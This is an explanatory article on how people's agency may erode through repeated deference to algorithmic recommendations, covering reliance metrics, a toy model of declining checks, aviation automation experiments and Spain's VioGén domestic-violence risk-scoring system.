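# How Human Agency Can Erode Through Repeated Deference to Algorithmic Recommendations

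## Reliance, deference and agency: the terms and how small shifts add up

In many offices and hospitals, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person has the final say on whether to follow it. Repeated deference could gradually erode that person's agency if they accept so many recommendations, with so little thought about each, that the system in practice makes the decisions. This could happen without any change in the rules and without any single acceptance doing identifiable harm. The idea draws on decades of automation research, which began largely in aviation, and on newer work about people who take advice from AI systems. The evidence is mixed on whether such erosion happens and how fast.

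Suppose an official in a city housing office decides applications for rent support. Each file comes with a recommendation to grant or refuse the application and, for grants, a monthly amount. She reads as much of the file as she likes, decides, and signs. Here, "recommendation" means any output that a person may accept or reject, including a risk score, an alert or a ranked list of songs.

### What lies behind an acceptance

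When she signs a grant that the system recommended, she relies on the recommendation. Reliance means acting on a recommendation, whether or not it is right to do so. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Either can exist without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

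Over-reliance is the narrower case of accepting a wrong recommendation that she could have recognised as wrong. If the system missed a second payslip in the file and she signs anyway, she has over-relied. If the applicant forged a payslip so well that nobody in the office could have told, the recommendation was just as wrong, but she has not over-relied. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance.

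An official defers to a system when she accepts its recommendation because the system gave it, without weighing the case herself. If the system is good, deferring will produce correct decisions most of the time. An official who weighs every case and agrees with the system each time is not deferring. The two officials look identical from outside, which is the main difficulty in studying the subject.

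When she delegates, unlike when she defers, she knowingly hands a task over and keeps the ability to judge that choice and reverse it. Suppose the system converts payslips into yearly income and gets 97 files in 100 right, while she gets 90. Handing over the arithmetic means seven fewer errors per hundred files and more time for hardship cases. She can still tell a plausible income from an absurd one, and she can take the task back if the system gets worse, so her agency is intact and arguably greater than before. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of whether a system that performs above human level should operate on its own. There is little reason to insist on her review if it adds only delay.

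*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats delegation as rational when a person prefers assistance because the system has a comparative advantage, and she either retains the capacity to do without it or accurately recognises what she has traded away. An official who knows she has forgotten how to work out an income passes this test, even though she can no longer reverse the choice on her own. Such losses can also build up when each step made sense at the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes enfeeblement, its term for a gradual loss of human capability and agency, to "the accumulation of individually rational choices".

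Human agency is a person's capacity to form judgements and make choices that are her own and that affect what happens. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support agency, defines it similarly but stresses action, describing it as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. The official loses part of this capacity if she stops forming a view, because her signature still changes people's lives but no longer reflects her own judgement. She loses the other part if a supervisor restores the recommendation whenever she departs from it, because her judgement then has no effect.

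Two older terms describe habits that lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available information, even when that information contradicts it. In a discussion of hiring, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive, from omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has so far worked well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) link it to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

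### Measuring reliance

Suppose that for one month the official writes down her own answer to each file before she sees the recommendation. She handles 200 files, each a choice between grant and refuse, and her first answer differs from the system's in 40. She switches to the system's answer in 24 of those and keeps her own in 16. A later audit finds that 20 of the 200 recommendations were wrong and that she accepted 12 of those 20. In 7 of the 12 she had given up a correct first answer, and in the other 5 her first answer was also wrong.

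| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations | 184 ÷ 200 = 92% |
| Override rate | recommendations changed ÷ all recommendations | 16 ÷ 200 = 8% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the system's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
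| Relative AI reliance | switches to a correct recommendation ÷ disagreements in which the system was right | 17 ÷ 25 = 68% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct first answers kept ÷ disagreements in which the official was right | 8 ÷ 15 = 53% |

The acceptance and override rates always sum to 100%. An acceptance rate of 92% overstates how much she deferred, because in 160 of those 184 files she had already reached the same answer alone. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which sets out the switch fraction and both relative measures, tests appropriate reliance only in cases of initial disagreement.

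The over-reliance rate in the table includes errors she could not have spotted. If 3 of the 12 errors she accepted rested on perfect forgeries, excluding them lowers the rate from 12 of 20 (60%) to 9 of 17 (about 53%). Definitions also differ between studies. Raees and Papangelis give a version that counts only correct first answers changed to wrong ones and divides by all initial disagreements, which yields 7 of 40, or 17.5%, on the same files. A 60% rate in one experiment and a 17.5% rate in another may therefore differ only because the formulas do. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, so the wrong advice stood about six times in ten.

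For numerical advice, such as the monthly amount, researchers use the weight of advice, an index that *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The official first thinks €400 is right, the system recommends €500, and she settles on €475. Her weight of advice is (475 − 400) ÷ (500 − 400) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully. If she had reacted against the recommendation and gone down to €380, the weight would be −0.2. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of €498, advice of €500 and a final figure of €510 give a weight of 6.

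According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of advice-taking in pathology, it is generally rational to move about halfway toward advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. That suits an adviser about as good as oneself. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the weight on the advice is w = r ÷ (1 + r) and r is how precise the person thinks the advice is relative to her own first estimate. If she thinks they are equally precise (r = 1), the weight is one half. The official's weight of 0.75 implies r = 3, so she treats the system as three times as precise as herself, and she may be right. A weight of exactly one would require r to be infinite, meaning that she would be ignoring her own estimate.

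All of these measures except the acceptance, override and over-reliance rates require the answer she gave before seeing the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this requirement in its assumptions, because without that answer there is no baseline for measuring the effect of the advice. Experimenters can ask for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. A case-handling system that displays the recommendation as soon as the file opens never records an initial answer. However, two-step experiments may show less deference than the same people would show in a job where the advice comes first, because having to commit to an answer makes them think about the case.

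### Four routes to growing deference

It takes more than one month's figures to determine whether the official defers more than she used to. Four mechanisms could increase her deference, and each would leave different evidence.

Trust may rise after a run of successes. If the system has been right in every file an official has looked into since January, she has reason to expect it to be right today, and part of that is sound learning. To isolate the effect of a track record, an experimenter would randomly assign people to see different records, then show everyone the same kind of recommendation, preferably a wrong one. Higher acceptance after the better record could then be attributed to the record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with a chatbot that advised on science and logic questions. Among participants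 who learned the right answer after each conversation, those who disagreed with an always-correct chatbot adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. That increase comes from an exploratory analysis, though, and the overall pattern across four experiments was that reliance started high and fell when people saw errors. Without feedback, participants relied on a chatbot with a good record no more than on one with a bad record. An official who never learns what happened to the applicants she refused is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

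The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study shows heavy over-reliance, but because every reader saw the 10 correct suggestions first, it can't show how much those suggestions contributed.

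The official may also check less, even if her opinion of the system stays the same. Month-by-month records of how often she opens the payslips before deciding, and for how long, could show this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which people who verified less made more commission errors, and *Check the box!* reports that how intensively people verified affected the quality of their decisions in AI-based preselection of job applicants. But activity logs can overstate how well she checks. The prescribing paper also describes people who opened enough information to expose an error and still made it, an effect researchers call looking but not seeing. A stronger test is to plant known errors among real files and compare how many she catches early and late in the year. Laboratory studies of complacency in monitoring tasks have long used failures in this way.

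Showing deskilling, the loss of unaided skill, requires a third kind of evidence. The office would have to switch the recommendation off for a random sample of files, once now and once a year later, and compare her accuracy with that of colleagues who never had the system. If only her accuracy fell, that would be deskilling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that repeated delegation can displace the practice that keeps a skill alive, and that only studies that follow users over time can settle when this becomes harmful. The same paper says it is not yet established whether human-like design contributes to lasting dependence. An official who has become worse at the task is right to accept more recommendations than before, because the system now outperforms her by a wider margin.

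Finally, the institution may make it harder to disagree than to accept. If accepting takes one click while overriding takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the override rate can fall without any change in what she believes. A test would change how hard it is to override while leaving the system alone. If overrides drop when the office introduces the form and recover when it abolishes it, while the first answers she writes down privately stay the same, the pressure explains the drop. Strictly speaking, she is then relying without deferring, since she still weighs the case before giving way. She would begin to defer if she stopped weighing cases because her view made no difference. The evidence for this route is more indirect than for the others. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether AI systems will merely advise clinicians who then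 decide, and imagines a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults the system because the department's guideline tells her to. It also says that high workload and time constraints make automation bias more likely. Both resemble institutional pressure, but neither is a penalty for disagreeing.

### A toy model of declining checks

Less checking also keeps trust high, because an official who checks less often finds fewer errors. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect this loop can have.

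At the start the official checks 80% of cases. Call a case uneventful if she notices nothing wrong in it, and let each uneventful case cut her checking rate by 3% of its current value. After n such cases in a row the rate is

checking rate = 80% × 0.97ⁿ

The rate falls from 80% to 77.6% after the first case, a drop of 2.4 percentage points, and every later drop is smaller. After 10 cases the rate is 59%, after 25 it is 37%, and after 50 it is about 17%. Over those 50 cases she makes 21 checks on average, compared with 40 if the rate had stayed at 80%. A supervisor who compares each case only with the one before it will not find a sudden change in how she works.

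If she then notices one error and the shock puts her back at 80%, that single jump of about 63 points undoes fifty small steps down. If real officials behave like this, each visible system failure reverses the erosion.

Her checking resets only if she notices an error. She has an 80% chance of checking a wrong recommendation at the start, but only a 17% chance after 50 uneventful cases. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, that checking a wrong one always exposes the error, and that she learns of errors in no other way. If her checking declines without a reset, she will make only about 27 more checks from the starting point (the sum of the series is 0.80 ÷ 0.03), however long she stays in the job. The chance that none of them catches an error is roughly 26%. The same chance applies after every reset, so on average she would go through about three resets before sliding towards not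 checking at all. This outcome depends on the assumptions. A rule that she must check one file in ten, or a steady trickle of complaints from applicants, would prevent it.

Actual changes of mind are also much less smooth than the model's curve. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials involving 240 people. In each trial, a person chose whether to use an AI answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials. It was more likely to change when the outcome was far from what the person had expected, which fits people reacting sharply when a trusted system makes an error and little or not at all when it succeeds again. This evidence suggests that a realistic curve would have long flat stretches and sudden jumps. It does not quite refute the model,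 because the trials measured stated beliefs rather than checking rates. Biswas and colleagues also stress that an unchanged rating may hide a change too small for the person to report, and the model's steps are that small, at most 2.4 points.

Writers on AI risk call this kind of damage accumulative harm, meaning harm that many acts or events produce together, though none is clearly harmful alone. The usual ways of tracking harm do not capture it well. In AI incident databases, an incident is an event, or in some definitions a series of events, recorded because an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The official's fifty cases contain no obvious candidate. A harm taxonomy, which sorts the harms or risks of AI systems into defined categories, can at least provide a name for such a loss.

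### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have also documented a tendency opposite to deference, called algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. People often forgive an algorithm's mistake less readily than a human one. An averse official would start with a low acceptance rate, and a single bad recommendation might lead her to override dozens of good ones. Each correct recommendation she rejects may leave a family without rent support.

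Neither tendency holds everywhere. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted computers less than was rational and others in which they trusted them too much. In their own comparison, participants followed chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Whether people trust a system too little or too much seems to depend on the task and on what they have seen the system do.

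So growing deference is a hypothesis to test, and a rising acceptance rate is weak evidence for it. Suppose the housing official accepts 70% of recommendations in January and 90% in December. She may have stopped thinking about them, or she may equally have learned that the system was right nine times in ten all along and got over an unfounded suspicion of it, in which case her decisions have improved. Telling these apart requires repeated measurement, but Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments treat reliance as fixed and do little to explore how it develops over time. Signs of growing deference would be a rise in the share of wrong recommendations she accepts, or a fall in her checks while the system's error rate stays the same.

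## Monitoring automation in the laboratory and the cockpit

Psychologists were looking for both of those signs in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms long before people took advice from chatbots. They mostly studied supervisors, who watch an automatic system fly the aircraft or run the plant and take over when it fails. This job differs from deciding housing applications one at a time, but in both, the person matters most in the few cases where the system is wrong.

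### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this kind of supervision tends to wear down the person doing it. Her short paper deals mainly with process plants and reports no new experiment. She starts from how engineers divide the work. They automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rare, difficult ones they cannot, along with the duty of monitoring the automation.

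But doing the routine work also kept operators in practice. A skilled operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves suffers too, because people recall it efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained from manual control, which later generations would never acquire.

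An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing. Manual operators, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual but now has less. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have only been watching lose track of the situation, and perhaps their skill, and then cannot take over properly when the system fails.

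Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

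Bainbridge's discussion is mostly about control, but one short passage is about advice. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Her remedies were a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, time in a simulator. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to act.

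She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there. She took this as a sign of how much people value their own skill. It also shows that long exposure to automation doesn't always make people content to defer to it.

### The complacency experiment

Bainbridge asserted that operators stop monitoring well once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested a version of this claim on 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a 24-person experiment with the same design.

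Participants had three jobs on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. The first two jobs were always manual. A computer monitored the gauges, and participants had to catch any malfunctions it missed. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. In the first group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 malfunctions per block for half the participants and 9 for the rest. In the second group, it alternated between those two levels every block. Both groups had an average of 4.5 missed malfunctions per block to find, so the difference between them was whether reliability stayed the same.

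The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these they caught in the first block, but they did in each of the following eleven. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

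This design is directly relevant to whether deference accumulates, because it scores the same people on known failures across twelve blocks. Parasuraman and his co-authors also predicted that the groups would start equal and then diverge.

The detailed results fit the toy model's gradual decline less well. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they monitored manually. Under automation, the variable group's detection rate returned to a high level and the constant group's did not, so the gap widened largely because the variable group improved. The constant group's results look more like a habit that formed quickly.

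The level of reliability also made no significant difference within the constant group. Over the first ten blocks, the less reliable computer missed 70 malfunctions and the more reliable one missed 20, yet the two sets of participants performed alike. If trust grew with each success and shrank with each failure, those with the less reliable computer should have watched more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues drew instead on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view if the device goes on behaving the same way. With 24 people spread over four versions of the task, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Participants also received little correction, because the program cleared any missed malfunction after ten seconds and someone looking elsewhere might never learn of it.

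When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient, regardless of the pattern of reliability. People could therefore monitor well, but did not when other work competed for their attention. This could be because the experimenters had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. But the constant group did no better than the variable group at either of those tasks, so its members gained nothing measurable from neglecting the gauges.

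The 1992 report also contains evidence against rapid erosion. In its other experiment, people alternated between doing a task by hand for ten minutes and leaving it to the computer for ten, repeating the cycle four times. Their manual performance showed no lasting decline. Ten minutes is too short for much forgetting, and the regular return to manual work may also have protected them. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates complacency on a computer, treats intermittently returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent it.

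### Missed events and wrong directives

The gauge experiment measured only what people failed to notice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) also measured how often people did something wrong because a computer told them to. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) summarises their paper, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full counts.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and gave directives that the instruments contradicted for another six. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always right, so following a wrong directive was over-reliance in the strict sense.

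| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first and third rows use different scoring: a wrong response counted as noticing the event, but not as a correct answer.

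The aid caused errors that people would otherwise have avoided, but they still responded correctly more often with it overall. It added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it worked properly. It reduced correct responses by about 0.38 per event when it missed a prompt and by about 0.65 when it gave a wrong directive, assuming that people without the aid would have handled the wrong-directive events correctly, as the totals suggest. If the two failures were equally common, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. In the experiment it failed on 12 in 100. This rough calculation assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as heavily and that all errors are equally serious, although shutting down a healthy engine is far more serious than forgetting to press a button.

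Excessive trust does not explain these results very well. Participants underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they answered the questionnaire afterwards and may have been trying to make sense of their own behaviour.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and action. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine in simulated flights when the alerting system falsely indicated a fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose one.

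Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling students that they must check all made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce missed events. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Skitka's partial success is compatible with this, since even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives. The review also found both problems among experts, so the results do not depend on students' inexperience.

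Each of these counts is a total for the whole session, which in the first experiment included a little over an hour of flying, so they don't show whether deference grew over time. Students who followed four wrong directives may have done so early, late or throughout.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Evidence on longer exposure comes from people who have worked with automation for most of their careers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a programmed route.

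The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. Only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which control movements to make. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they went off course in just 1 of 48 assignments. They strayed from an assigned speed in 7 of 48, against 4 of 48 with everything switched on, a difference that was not statistically significant. Partial automation caused more trouble than manual flying in one phase, when pilots break off a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in that phase when they steered by the flight director and left the thrust to the computer, but only 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

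The pilots were much weaker at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three went below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. One of the 16 completed the exercise without any such error.

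Casner's team also disabled the alerting system and introduced instrument faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they did not always diagnose it. When the heading indicator went wrong, 63% compared it with the other instruments and 56% identified the fault. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the faults.

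These results match an older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues see the influence of such research in the rules on how recently a pilot must have flown. Pilots who carry no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual reference, but the limit for instrument flight, which demands more thought, is six months. Limiting inactivity does little to prevent the loss of skills through automation, though, because an airline pilot who flies every week counts as active even if the computer does the navigating. Many airlines let pilots switch the automation off occasionally to practise,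 but none of the 16 pilots in the simulator study ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

Casner's team tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had always navigated by hand. The study therefore cannot establish that automation causes pilots to lose proficiency, although *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article, presented it as doing so. The simulated flight was also harder than a real airline flight, because the copilot, who was working with the experimenters, offered no advice and pointed out no anomalies. Researchers have since attempted a before-and-after comparison in colonoscopy.

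The best evidence for a mechanism comes from what the pilots were thinking about. The experimenters asked them roughly every two minutes whether their thoughts were on the flight. With the automation fully on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills depends on whether they follow the flight in their heads while the computer navigates. But some people may simply be more distractible, which alone could produce both the wandering thoughts and the errors.

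### From hours of monitoring to years of advice

The laboratory results apply most directly to systems that raise alerts, where the person's job is to notice what the system has missed. They apply less closely to the housing official's work. A gauge outside its range is obvious at a glance, so participants who missed one had mostly failed to look. The official may read the file and still find the system's answer persuasive. But checking a file might take her ten minutes, which gives her more reason to skip it than anyone had in the simulator. Her other applications compete for her attention as the joystick and the fuel tanks did for the participants'.

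Nobody can predict from the laboratory results how many months the effect would take to appear in an official who sees one wrong recommendation a week. The computer in the experiment missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, and detection rates diverged after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even when automation is 99% reliable, but the most reliable system they tested caught 87.5% of malfunctions. Over years on the job, unlike in a two-hour session, the official's skills have time to fade, but complaints, audits and conversations with colleagues also give her chances to discover errors.

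Bainbridge's point about practice transfers more easily, because it does not depend on watching a display. An official who works out an applicant's income before looking at the system's figure, rather than just reading the figure and signing, is still practising, like a pilot who follows the route in her head. Getting people to keep up the effort is harder. Telling Skitka's students that they must check did not make them check more reliably, and Casner and colleagues doubted whether people can get much better at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

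## Risk scores in Spanish policing and American courts

Like the housing official, Spanish police officers who handle domestic violence cases review software recommendations one case at a time. The software, part of a system called VioGén that Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007, recommends a risk level, and an officer keeps it or changes it. Officers reportedly keep about 95% of the recommendations, which critics have taken as a sign that they no longer judge for themselves. By contrast, American judges who receive risk scores for defendants often depart from the recommendations, and judges in Kentucky returned to their earlier practices within a few years.

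### How VioGén ties protection to a score

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer gathers information from her and others, such as the man, witnesses and medical staff, and then fills in a form. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes the version in use from 2016. That version had 39 yes-or-no items about the reported violence, the man's behaviour and history, the woman's vulnerability, and how much danger she thought she was in.

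The software adds up preset weights for the items present, and the total places the case at one of five levels. The level expresses the risk that the man will attack her again, not how serious the reported attack was. The score ranges below come from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and the protective measures and review times come from the ministry's book.

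| Risk level | Total score | Examples of compulsory police protection | Next routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | up to 9.4 | Information on rights and advice on self-protection | None listed |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | A 24-hour contact number and occasional phone calls | Every 60 days |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace | Every 30 days |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | Frequent patrols and a request for electronic monitoring of the man | Within 7 days |
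| Extreme | above 45.3 | A permanent guard and close surveillance of the man | Within 72 hours |

A one-point increase in a woman's total, from 21 to 22, changes her protection from phone calls to patrols. According to Eticas, the designers set the lowest boundary so that few women who later suffered more violence would fall below it. They also kept the number of cases at each level in proportion to the resources available for protection. The levels reflect police capacity as well as danger, so an officer might reasonably want more protection for a woman even if the software has estimated her risk correctly.

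When the officer finishes the form, the software summarises the answers and prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the level. Sources conflict on how an officer who disagrees may change it. González Álvarez and colleagues write that the officer can assign whatever level seems most appropriate and give reasons, and they don't mention any limit on raising or lowering it. Eticas, describing a version released in March 2019, states that officers can raise the level but never lower it.

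Officers did lower the algorithm's risk rating in at least one case. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, discusses a September 2020 judgment in which the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, found against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and Civil Guard officers lowered this to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. A judge then refused her a protection order, and her husband killed her a month later.

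So officers could lower the score for at least part of VioGén's history. They may well have been limited to raising it from 2019, since the killing probably happened before the new version came in. The case also shows that an override is not always a sign of good judgement. The officers had left out that the man had a record of gender violence, that the woman was injured and he was not, that the children had been present, and that she alleged sexual violence. These omissions made the score too low, and the officers' override then lowered it further.

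Del Pozo Pérez considers the police assessment decisive for the judge and takes the case as a warning against trusting algorithms completely. But the officers had overridden the algorithm to set the risk level that the judge cited. The judge's order also relied on the couple's contradictory accounts, injury reports from both of them and the man's supposed lack of a criminal record, and the prosecutor had asked her to refuse. If she deferred to anyone, it was to the police, although she may have believed that the level was the software's result.

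### Where the 95% comes from

González Álvarez and colleagues report that officers agreed with the automatic result about 95% of the time, and Eticas gives the same figure. Both cite a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona, whom the ministry's book lists among its collaborators, so the two figures come from a single measurement. The study describes officers using forms that predate the new versions the ministry introduced in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

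The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also reports that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time, a figure it attributes to the newspaper's investigation the year before. The article doesn't give the sample or period. If the newspaper made a new measurement, acceptance had changed little in ten years. That would be evidence against a steady growth in deference, but compatible with a habit that formed in VioGén's first years and persisted. If the newspaper took the figure from older work, it can't show whether acceptance changed.

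The 2014 figure of 95% is the share of scores that officers left unchanged, but Eticas at one point treats it as a share of officers. It writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, and infers that they are "delegating their agency onto the system". If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95% of scores would stand even though every officer still overrode the software sometimes. The inference wouldn't follow even if the figure did describe officers, because they can agree with the software without deferring to it.

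Officers also exercise judgement before any score exists. The form asks whether the man shows exaggerated jealousy, whether he harasses the woman, and whether he has shown a lack of respect for authority. The officer has to decide whether forty text messages in a day count as harassment. An officer who believes that a woman is in serious danger can answer "yes" to the borderline items, get the risk level she wanted, and accept it. Her acceptance counts towards the 95% even though she determined the result. An officer who rushes through the form also affects the outcome without overriding anything, as the Civil Guard case shows.

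### The audit and the overhaul

Eticas had asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered to audit the system internally for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas therefore audited it from outside, without access to the software or its data. With the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity for survivors, it interviewed 31 women who had gone through a VioGén assessment. It also surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two civil society representatives.

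More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had to answer it soon after being attacked, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. About a third never learned what risk level they had received. One woman thought the score set the distance in metres for a restraining order.

The ministry objected to the audit's reliance on 31 interviews, which is a fair criticism of its percentages. VioGén held more than 670,000 cases by January 2022, while the women interviewed came from four regions and one charity's network. Eticas concedes that it may not be able to generalise from so few. The interviews can still establish that a problem exists, even if they cannot show how common it is. A woman in shock who cannot recall dates gives the officer poor answers, and the software computes an unreliable score from them.

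The interviews have a more serious limitation as evidence about deference, because none was with a police officer. The women could describe how officers treated them, but not whether officers had thought about the score before keeping it. The audit also examined public records of 126 women who had reported violence before their partners killed them. It counted a case as a false negative, a missed danger, if the woman had received no protection. Courts also decide on protection orders, so that count mixes the software's errors with those of officers and judges.

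In January 2025 the government announced a replacement, VioGén 2. The New York Times reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and that officers have to enter more information about her. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry department responsible for the police, signed the new protocol on 15 January, to take effect on 30 June. According to the protocol's preamble, there had been more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007.

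The 95% figures are all from the old system and would be hard to compare with a rate from the new one. Under the old form, an officer who thought a woman was at some risk could raise "not appreciated" to "low". The new software makes that correction unnecessary. If such corrections made up a large share of overrides, the acceptance rate would rise in 2025 even if officers examined every case as carefully as before.

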